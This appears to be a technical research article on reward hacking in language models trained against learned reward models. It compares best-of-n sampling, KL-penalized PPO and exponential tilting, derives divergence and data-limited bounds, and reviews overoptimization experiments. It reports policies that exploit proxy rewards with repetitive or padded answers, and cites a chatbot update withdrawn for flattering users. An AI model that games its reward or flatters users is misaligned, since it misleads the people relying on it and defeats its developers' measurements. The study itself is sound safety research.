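# Does reward hacking shrink when optimization stays within the training distribution?

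## What confining optimization means, and two ways a learned reward fails

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score in ways that the people who set up the score do not value. It is common in systems trained against a reward model, a neural network that predicts which outputs people would approve of. No reward model matches human judgment exactly, and searching hard for high scores tends to turn up the mismatches. Some remedies limit the search, either by restricting the system to behaviors that already occur in some dataset or by penalizing it for straying from them. The rationale is that a reward model should be most reliable on behavior similar to what it learned from.

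A well-known failure shows why this reasoning needs checking. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that endorsed nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Lambert recounts the sequence in *Lecture 9* of a course on training from human feedback. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in comparison tests preferred the new version, although expert testers said it "felt off". Flattery is familiar to raters, so keeping the model close to familiar behavior might not have prevented the trouble.

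### How a reward model is learned and optimized

A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard way to train such a policy, in which developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers written by people. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference policy, which optimization starts from or stays close to.

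Next, annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. In one pair from the PRISM dataset, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator prefers the second answer. Developers then take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number r, and train it to predict such choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

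P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores predict a 50% chance of either choice, a one-point lead predicts a 73% chance that the higher-scoring option is chosen, and a three-point lead predicts 95%. These predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

The comparison doesn't show why the annotator chose the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. A reward model that learns "longer is better" from many such pairs will predict the annotators' choices quite well. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), commonly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to raise its average score from the reward model, so it also trains the policy toward whatever the reward model learned by mistake.

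The reward model's score is the proxy reward. The true reward is what the designers want, which nobody can measure directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human judge. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They call the large model's score the gold reward. This setup lets them measure the gap between the proxy and the judge, but not any gap between the judge's labels and what people intend.

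Overoptimization is the stage at which further optimization raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, while its true reward falls.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives to a response y, and π(y) the probability after optimization. The support of π₀ is the set of responses with π₀(y) > 0. If a program picks its answers from a library of 50 recorded ones, the support is those 50 answers, and optimization cannot add another.

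A language model's support excludes almost nothing. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that such a model gives positive probability to every finite string over its vocabulary, unless the sampling software rules out some tokens (word fragments). A response of 100 tokens, each with a 1% chance of following the ones before, has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. It is in the support, but in practice the reference policy will never produce it. Training could raise its probability to 50% without literally leaving the support.

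Density is what matters in practice. The density ratio, w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y), is how many times more likely a response has become. A response that goes from 2% to 10% has a ratio of 5. Three summaries of this ratio are common in the literature.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log density ratio under the optimized policy, in units called nats:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln w(y)

The chi-squared divergence uses squares, so large ratios weigh much more. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, write it with a factor of one half, which many textbooks omit:

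χ²(π‖π₀) = ½ Σ π₀(y) (w(y) − 1)²

Coverage describes how much probability the reference policy gives to the behavior of some other policy, typically a good one that the designers would like to reach. The usual coefficient is the average density ratio:

C(π) = Σ π(y) w(y) = 1 + 2χ²(π‖π₀)

A low coefficient means good coverage. If the reference policy gives the correct answer to a question 5% of the time, a policy that always gives that answer has a coefficient of 1/0.05 = 20.

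The table compares two policies. Each moves probability toward a single response and scales all the others down in proportion.

| | Shift toward a common response | Shift toward a rare response |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 50% | 0.1% |
| Probability after | 90% | 10% |
| Density ratio of that response | 1.8 | 100 |
| KL divergence | 0.37 nats | 0.37 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.32 | 4.9 |
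| Coverage coefficient | 1.6 | 10.8 |

The two policies are equally far from the reference in KL divergence, but the second is fifteen times farther in chi-squared divergence. KL averages logarithms, so a hundredfold increase in probability counts as only 4.6 in the average.

The difference matters for bounding reward errors. Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1 on responses from the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on the optimized policy's responses is at most 0.1 × √C, which is 0.13 after the shift toward the common response and 0.33 after the shift toward the rare one. KL gives a weaker guarantee. Wahi shows that if the proxy's errors all lie in an interval of width M, a move of d nats changes the average error by at most M√(d/2). With both rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, M can be as large as 2, so the limit at 0.37 nats is 0.86,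 which rules out very little.

### Two distributions behind one phrase

"Staying within the training distribution" can mean staying close to the responses the reward model was trained on, or to the responses the policy produces before optimization. All the distances above are measured from the reference policy, so they show how close a response is to the reward model's training data only if the two distributions match.

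The reward model's training distribution sometimes matches the policy's. Gao and colleagues built their comparisons from the policy's own responses, as did Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, include the match in their theory by measuring the reward model's squared error on responses drawn from the reference policy.

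But a developer may also download a reward model trained on other chatbots' answers. The developer's policy can then produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, even at distance zero from its own reference policy. Conversely, a reward model trained on a broad mixture can stay accurate on responses that the reference policy seldom gives.

Even if the distributions match perfectly, the data will not contain every response. A response with probability 0.1% for a given prompt appears in about one in 500 pairs sampled for that prompt, so the reward model will probably never have been trained on it.

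### From a fixed library to unpenalized RL

The methods differ in how far they let the density ratio grow. Choosing from a fixed library confines the optimizer most, because it can at most put all its probability on the top-scoring item. People can also inspect every item beforehand.

Best-of-n comes next. It draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact distribution. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses tie, best-of-n returns y with probability

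F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Best-of-n sampling therefore makes no response more than n times as likely as before. The KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Researchers had long treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, and sometimes a loose one. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is.

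A penalty on distance from the reference policy is a softer constraint. The policy maximizes the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, and the best solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, some density ratios can reach about e¹⁰, or 22,000. Huang and colleagues (2024) show that adding a chi-squared penalty of the same strength lowers the maximum ratio to the order of 1 + 1/β, here 11. Unpenalized RL has no such maximum, so only the length of training and the details of the algorithm limit how far the policy moves.

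This ordering is rough, since a large enough n makes best-of-n looser than RL with a stiff penalty. It also ranks methods by how far they can move the policy, which doesn't determine how much harm the move does. Wahi gives a small counterexample with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, where the proxy wrongly gives the second a reward of 1 and so overstates the starting policy's value by 0.33. One policy moves to probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%, a KL distance of 0.28 nats, and the overstatement falls to 0.15. Another moves only 0.013 nats, but toward the second output, and the overstatement rises to 0.40.

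### The winner's curse

In an auction where every bidder estimates the value of the same item, the highest bid tends to come from the bidder who overestimated most. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to this effect, called the winner's curse. Each candidate's proxy reward is partly quality and partly error, so picking the highest score selects for both, even when every candidate is ordinary.

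Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They model the proxy as the goal plus random noise, and they regard the effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

How large is it? *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives a formula for selection among candidate changes to a system, and the same arithmetic applies to responses. With normally distributed quality and noise, the winner's score overstates its true value by

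(1 − h²) σ κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real quality, and κ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, so that h² is one half and σ is 1.41. With n = 100, the winner's score is 3.5 points above average and its real quality is 1.8 points above average. With n = 1,000, these figures rise to 4.6 and 2.3.

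So both the overstatement and the true reward grow with n. With this kind of noise, optimization raises the true reward by less than the proxy suggests, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that if normally distributed noise were the only defect, the gold reward would always rise with the proxy.

The result depends heavily on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same sum of goal and error with other distributions. When very large errors are common enough (the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the correlation between proxy and goal turns negative among the top scores, so beyond some point a higher score predicts a worse result. This can happen even when every candidate comes from the training distribution.

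### Extrapolation error

The other failure occurs only with unfamiliar behavior. A reward model fits a pattern to the responses in its training data, and the pattern may not hold outside their range. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart and describe two ways it can happen. The fitted relationship may be a simplification that works only in the observed range, as when a straight line approximates a gentle curve. Or the actual relationship may change beyond some boundary. Their example is the relationship between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the distinction between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the one between interpolation and extrapolation.

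Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example for language models. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher, and optimization will then make answers longer past the point where extra length helps.

The problem appeared early in offline RL, which learns from a fixed record of past actions without trying new ones. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) attributes failures of such algorithms to choosing actions by estimated value without considering how accurate the estimate is. It proposes making the policy visit situations and actions similar to those in the record, where data can correct the estimates. This is a direct and strong argument for confinement as a remedy for extrapolation error.

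The two failures are hard to separate, and the terms for them are not used consistently. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate on historical data but recommends a treatment from a region where data are sparse. The predicted benefit does not exist. The paper calls this the winner's curse, although the error that selection picked out came from sparse data, which makes it extrapolation in the sense used here.

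### A flawed response at 0.1%

Suppose for some prompt the proxy ranks a flawed response above all others, and the reference policy produces this response with probability 0.1%. Best-of-n returns it whenever it is among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| n | Chance that best-of-n returns the flawed response | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 95 |
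| 1,000 | 63% | 632 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 993 |

At n = 5,000 the system gives the flawed response almost every time, even though every candidate is a sample from the reference policy and therefore within its support. Confining optimization to the support delayed the failure but did not prevent it. The delay is useful, because a developer who stops at n = 100 avoids the flaw nine times out of ten, but its length depends on how rare the flaw was under the reference policy.

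Wahi compares two proxies in an example with five possible outputs. Under the first, the overrated outputs are rare, with reference probabilities of 3.5% and 0.5%. Best-of-n raises the expected true reward from 0.31 to 0.68 at n = 8, then lowers it toward 0.10 as the rarest output is selected more often. Under the second, the worst error is on the most common output, which has a reference probability of 50% and a true reward of zero. The expected true reward falls from the start, reaching 0.18 at n = 2. Staying close to the reference policy gives no protection when that policy often produces outputs that the proxy overrates.

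Which of the two failures the 0.1% response represents depends on the reward model's training data, not on the probabilities. If the data held many similar responses and the model still scores this one too high, the mistake is an ordinary error that selection has picked out. If the data held nothing like it, the mistake is extrapolation, even though the policy could already produce the response.

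Researchers disagree about which kind of failure causes most of the harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the common account, in which strong optimization pushes the policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely represented. Gao and colleagues likewise expected extremal Goodhart to explain most of the decline in their gold reward. They reasoned that normally distributed noise could not produce a decline, but acknowledged that noise of another shape could. Wahi treats distance from the reference policy as one possible control on error, not as the general cause.

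If extrapolation causes most of the harm, confinement should remove most of it. If most of the harm comes from selection among ordinary candidates, a confined optimizer will reach the same bad responses more slowly, and only a better reward model or less optimization will help. Determining how much harm each failure causes requires experiments, especially ones in which the optimizer never leaves the data.

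## Best-of-n and PPO against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of a confined optimizer, best-of-n, with an unconfined one, PPO. They ran both against the same reward models and tracked the gold reward as optimization went on. Their models are from the GPT-3 era, but later studies of overoptimization still mostly use the same design.

### The design

The policy in the main experiments was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, which Gao and colleagues had fine-tuned on human-written answers to a broad range of instructions. The 6B gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of this policy's answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, so the labels contained no random noise. The researchers trained each proxy on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest to check its predictions.

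The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats of KL divergence. One pool of N answers per prompt is enough to estimate the whole curve. With the pool ranked from lowest to highest proxy score, the i-th answer is the best of n randomly chosen answers with probability binom(i − 1, n − 1) / binom(N, n), where binom(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. Averaging gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold score for any n up to N.

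PPO ran without a KL penalty, except in runs that tested the penalty. The researchers then shifted all scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero.

One riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how best-of-n behaves with a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
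| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scored the tornado response higher than the sponge response, although both came from the unoptimized policy. The gold reward is erratic on single prompts, and on this one it recovers at the end. The average over many prompts is much smoother, rising at first and then falling.

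### How far best-of-n can move

The bound on best-of-n's density ratio follows from the previous section's formula for its probabilities, F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. If no two responses tie, F − F⁻ is just π₀(y). The difference of powers factors as

Fⁿ − F⁻ⁿ = (F − F⁻)(Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²F⁻ + … + F⁻ⁿ⁻¹)

The second bracket has n terms, each at most 1, so the density ratio is at most n. The ratio is close to n only for rare responses that the proxy ranks near the top.

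To derive the KL divergence, suppose that every response is so rare that no two draws coincide. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given one. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n uⁿ⁻¹, which is also its density ratio. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

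KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that ln u averages −1/n for the best of n draws.

The formula is exact only if no single response has positive probability, as with a continuous range of outputs. For a language model, Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If δ is 10⁻¹², the error at n = 60,000 is below 0.01 nats. But for a question like "What is the capital of France?", where the model keeps giving the same few answers, they find that the formula noticeably overstates the distance even at n of about 20. Published best-of-n curves that rely on the formula therefore overstate the distance at which the method reaches a given reward.

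Coverage deteriorates faster than KL divergence grows. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a family of divergences for best-of-n, including the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. That bound implies a coefficient of at most n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. At n = 1,000, the coefficient can reach 500 while the KL divergence is only 5.9 nats. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on ordinary responses could then be off by as much as 2.2 on average on the selected ones.

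### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measure distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fit the gold reward as a function of d, using one formula for each method. The coefficients α and β in these formulas differ between methods and reward models. The fitted gold reward peaks where the curve's slope is zero.

| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward at distance d | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
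| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β ln d |
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which all gains are gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Best-of-n loses everything it gained at twice the distance of its peak, which is four times the KL divergence. The RL curve reaches that point at 2.7 times the distance of its own peak, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

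The far end of the best-of-n curve is hard to reach because it requires so many samples. If we take α = 1 and β = 0.2 for illustration, the curve peaks at 6.25 nats, or n of about 1,400. The gains would be gone at 25 nats, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion samples per prompt.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The RL form has less support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near that point, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed another parameter.

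With larger proxies, the gold reward peaks higher and at a larger KL divergence. For RL, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, while β fell as the proxies grew. More preference data helps too, and Aouad and colleagues estimate that the KL divergence worth using grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A larger policy made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence and with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

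The proxy reward rises roughly in a straight line with d. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between its slope and α to the winner's curse, and β mostly to extrapolation error. This reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because it never varies one of these failures while holding the other fixed. Gold reward also falls under best-of-n, where every candidate is a sample from the reference policy. Extrapolation could still be responsible there. A run at n = 60,000 draws a third as many answers for one prompt as the 90,000 training pairs contain for all prompts, so the winner may well be unlike anything the proxy learned from.

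Their reading does lead to a prediction. Suppose developers collect fresh comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model, so that optimization covers the distance d in k equal stages. If the coefficients stay constant and distances add up, the RL curve becomes

d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Retraining would add β d ln k to the gold reward by reducing the damage from extrapolation. It would leave the part due to α, the winner's curse, unchanged. They left the experiment to future work.

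### Equal distance and equal proxy reward

At the same KL divergence, RL has raised the proxy reward less than best-of-n, so it has done less optimizing per nat. It has also improved the gold reward less and overoptimized less, but this doesn't by itself show that RL is less prone to overoptimization.

Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead gives similar curves for best-of-n and RL. RL starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so it needs a larger proxy gain to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it later peaks at a higher gold reward than best-of-n.

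RL moves much farther from the reference policy than best-of-n does to reach the same proxy reward, so comparing them helps test whether distance itself causes the harm. If distance caused most of it, RL should end up with clearly less gold reward for the same proxy gain. RL does get less at first, which fits the idea that some of its early gains come from answers the proxy misjudges. But its gold reward peaks higher than best-of-n's, which is evidence against distance as the main cause. Overall, the harm in this experiment tracks the increase in proxy reward more closely than the distance the policy has moved.

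One weakness of the experiment is that the gold model and the proxies have the same architecture and similar pretraining. PPO might find answers that both the gold model and the proxy overrate, and these would look like real improvements. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models could keep their results from carrying over to human judges.

### Why KL divergence cannot rank the methods

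Changes that have nothing to do with reward can increase a policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy makes ten independent choices between equally good phrasings, each with even odds, and training happens to fix all ten. Each fixed choice adds 0.69 nats, for a total of 6.9, which is more than the KL divergence of best-of-1,000, but the answers are no better or worse. Raising a response's probability from 0.1% to 10%, as in the previous section's example, adds only 0.37 nats, but does a lot of damage if the response is harmful.

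Best-of-n changes the reference policy little more than is needed to raise the proxy reward. It reweights responses only by their rank under the proxy, and Beirami and colleagues find in small examples that its win rate against the reference policy, as scored by the proxy, is close to the highest possible at the same KL divergence. PPO instead updates the policy in successive steps. Gao and colleagues observed that without a KL penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of n. Some of PPO's divergence raises the reward, and some is a side effect of training.

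KL divergence remains useful within one method. Curves plotted against it were smooth for both optimizers, and the peaks barely moved when the policy grew. But a limit of, say, 10 nats means something different for each method, so a developer can't apply a safe limit measured with best-of-n to PPO.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Developers usually run PPO with a KL penalty, so Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made training settle closer to the reference policy, but the gold reward at each distance along the way was the same as without a penalty. The penalty therefore affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping the unpenalized run earlier.

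The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance, as one would expect, because it discourages changes that don't increase that reward. But the gold reward at that distance did not measurably improve, so the gap between the two rewards widened.

The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. PPO also discourages large departures from a recent version of the policy, which indirectly slows the drift from the starting point. They could not explain why this indirect effect seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

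### The comparison with human judges

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier, similar comparison with people as the judges. The researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to labelers' choices between summaries. They included a KL penalty partly to keep the policy from producing summaries too different from those the reward model had seen, which is the usual argument for keeping optimization within the training distribution.

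In an appendix they report that, at a given average proxy reward, labelers judged summaries from best-of-n and PPO to be of similar quality, though PPO was farther from the supervised starting policy. They list the distances but give no figures for the quality comparison, so readers can't tell how close the two methods were in quality. The following policies all started from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and optimized the same reward model.

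| Method | Setting | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 8 | 1.2 |
| Best-of-n | n = 64 | 3.2 |
| Best-of-n | n = 512 | 5.2 |
| PPO | penalty 0.10 | 3.8 |
| PPO | penalty 0.07 | 9.4 |
| PPO | penalty 0.05 | 19.0 |

Halving the penalty made PPO move five times as far. Best-of-n would need nearly 500 million samples per post to reach 19 nats.

PPO also overoptimized the reward model, as judged by human labelers. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences. A policy 250 nats from its starting point wrote long, poor summaries full of quirks, although they still conveyed the gist of the post. The reward model in that test was trained on few outputs from optimized policies, and the only PPO policy among them was 1.8 nats from its starting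 point.

Stiennon and colleagues then collected more comparisons, including thousands between summaries from PPO policies, and trained a new reward model. Its agreement with labelers gives a rough check on how well it extrapolates. The 6.7-billion-parameter version agreed with them on 70% of pairs from the supervised policy and 62% of pairs from a PPO policy 14 nats away. Labelers' agreement with one another also fell, from 71% to about 60%, so the drop probably occurred because the PPO summaries were harder to tell apart, not because the reward model failed on unfamiliar text. The reward model still predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did, so 14 nats was not too far for a reward model whose training data included similar policies.

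### Reproductions with later models

In the closest reproduction, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used open models. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with a 7-billion-parameter model of human preferences as the gold standard. PPO overoptimized much as it had in the original experiment, but best-of-n did so less readily. Even at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, they found a decline in the gold score difficult to observe until they mislabeled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Noisy labels are more realistic than the perfectly consistent ones in the original experiment, so a real best-of-n system may decline earlier than a noise-free test suggests.

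Their PPO curves extend to a KL divergence of 150, but this number can't be compared with the best-of-n figures because they estimate PPO's divergence as half the average squared log density ratio, which is accurate only for small changes to the policy. If every response had a log ratio of 17, the true divergence would be 17 nats, but the estimate would be about 145.

The sample answers show that the two methods can fail differently. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, both systems named the right one. The best-of-n system then added a garbled remark about a direct flight from San Francisco, while the PPO policy repeated over and over that the airport was a major hub for a variety of airlines. PPO had learned to produce this repetition, which best-of-n could return only if the starting policy happened to write it. These are selected examples, but they illustrate a kind of failure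 that is less likely when answers are confined to what the starting policy writes, even if the average scores look alike.

In Coste and colleagues' PPO runs with noisy labels, a KL penalty of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but significantly reduced gold reward. This need not contradict the early-stopping account, since a penalty that stops the policy before gold reward peaks would also reduce it. They also found that a proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons did not predict its robustness. Among five proxies that differed only in their random seeds, the one with the worst validation loss was not overoptimized, while some with better losses were.

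Tests on newer models mostly repeat the best-of-n half of the experiment, over a shorter range. *APLOT* (2025) sampled answers from Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and judged them with a 27-billion-parameter gold model. With a reward model trained by the paper's own method, the gold reward rose steadily across the range, unlike with the other proxies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) took n up to 405, or 5 nats, with small Gemma models. Of the three proxies compared, a standard Bradley–Terry reward model gave its chosen answers the highest proxy scores, but those answers received the lowest gold scores.

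Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, the largest in this line of work, to compare best-of-n with tilting, their name for the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem. The same relationship between KL divergence and gold reward fitted both procedures well. They did not run PPO, but the result suggests that the gap between best-of-n and PPO at equal KL divergence comes from how PPO trains, because an exact optimizer of the penalized objective behaves much like best-of-n.

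Other evidence suggests that PPO places greater demands on a reward model than best-of-n does. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) mostly tests whether reward models can pick the one correct answer out of four. Scores correlated strongly with how well the same reward models worked in best-of-n sampling. They were a less reliable guide for PPO, where results could degrade significantly if the reward model and the policy came from different model families. The top scorer on the benchmark could therefore work well in best-of-n but give PPO a poor training signal. This is only indirect evidence about distance from the training data, because the finding concerns model families.

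## Selecting from a fixed pool that the reward model was trained to judge

PPO can produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, so its failures mix the reward model's ordinary errors with errors from extrapolation. A cleaner test is to train the reward model on the reference policy's responses and then let the optimizer choose only among further responses from that policy. Aouad and colleagues ran such a test in September 2026 to find out how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support.

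### The pool and the two optimizers

Their reference policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open chat model. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and picked the better response in each pair. The researchers then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

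For the test, the researchers drew 8,192 responses from the reference policy for each of 128 new prompts, then applied two optimizers to these responses. The first was best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.0 nats from the reference policy. The second was exponential tilting, the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem. A large penalty β leaves all responses about equally likely, and a small one puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring response.

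### Peak reward and the number of comparisons

For each proxy, the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any amount of optimization. This peak rose slowly with the number of training comparisons M, in proportion to √(ln M). Across ten 0.6B proxies trained on different amounts of data, that formula fitted the best-of-n peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. With tilting, the R² for √(ln M) was 0.991. The fit was nearly as good for the larger proxies, and R² stayed at about 0.95 or higher when added noise changed a third of the labels.

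The slow growth is better established than the exact formula. For the 0.6B proxy, ln M without the square root fitted almost equally well (0.990), and a statistical test could not distinguish the two fits. For the larger proxies with clean labels, the test favored the square root. Some of the agreement between best-of-n and tilting is guaranteed, because at full strength both always return the pool's top scorer.

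The small datasets covered fewer prompts than the large ones and gave the reward model less training. Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, so the 600 comparisons in the smallest dataset cover only two prompts. A reward model trained on them had to judge answers to 128 unfamiliar prompts, which is a kind of extrapolation even though every answer came from the reference policy. Each reward model also made a single pass through its data with 600 comparisons per update, so the model with the smallest dataset received one update and the model with all the data received 500. Some of the improvement from adding data may therefore come from longer training rather than more information.

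### The data-limited bound

Aouad and colleagues derive the square-root form from a simplified model. It has a large set of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The policy knows the M comparisons and which responses suit the prompt, and picks one. If its average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K nats, its expected gain Δ in gold reward satisfies

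Δ ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain once using K and once using M, and the smaller bound applies.

Consider K first. The reference policy picks without knowing the rewards, so the reward R of its pick satisfies E[exp(t(R − μ))] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2) for every t > 0. By a standard inequality, a move of K nats away from a distribution can raise the average of any quantity f to at most K + ln E[exp(f)], where E is the average under the original distribution. With f = t(R − μ), this becomes

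tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which gives the tightest bound, yields Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

Now consider M. The comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They carry no information about any other response, whose expected reward therefore remains μ. The policy can gain only by picking a response that appears in the comparisons and suits the prompt. Its gain is at most the average of Z, the largest value of R − μ among those responses, or zero if all of them are below average. There are at most 2pM such responses on average. Since the exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials,

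E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2)

Jensen's inequality gives exp(tE[Z]) ≤ E[exp(tZ)]. Taking logarithms leads to the same expression as before, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so Δ ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The table works this out for p = 0.01 and σ = 1, with K large enough that only the data limit the gain.

| Comparisons (M) | Largest possible gain | KL divergence at which data become the limit | Best-of-n at that divergence |
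|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.3 | 2.6 nats | n ≈ 34 |
| 4,800 | 3.0 | 4.6 nats | n ≈ 260 |
| 38,400 | 3.6 | 6.6 nats | n ≈ 2,100 |
| 300,000 | 4.2 | 8.7 nats | n ≈ 16,000 |

With 500 times as much data, the largest possible gain nearly doubles. Each additional nat of useful optimization requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. A developer with 600 comparisons who runs best-of-1,000, at 5.9 nats, has optimized more than twice as far as the data can justify, even though every candidate is an ordinary sample from the reference policy. The right amount of optimization depends on the data even within the reference policy's support, so no single KL limit suits every reward model.

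These figures are only illustrative, because Aouad and colleagues did not measure p. The researchers prove that a good choice of comparisons can achieve gains of the same order as the bound, but at realistic sizes the gains can be far below it. Their construction compares every pair within a small set of responses, so 300,000 comparisons rank only 774 responses. With p = 0.01, about eight of these suit a given prompt, and the best of eight normal draws averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, not 4.2.

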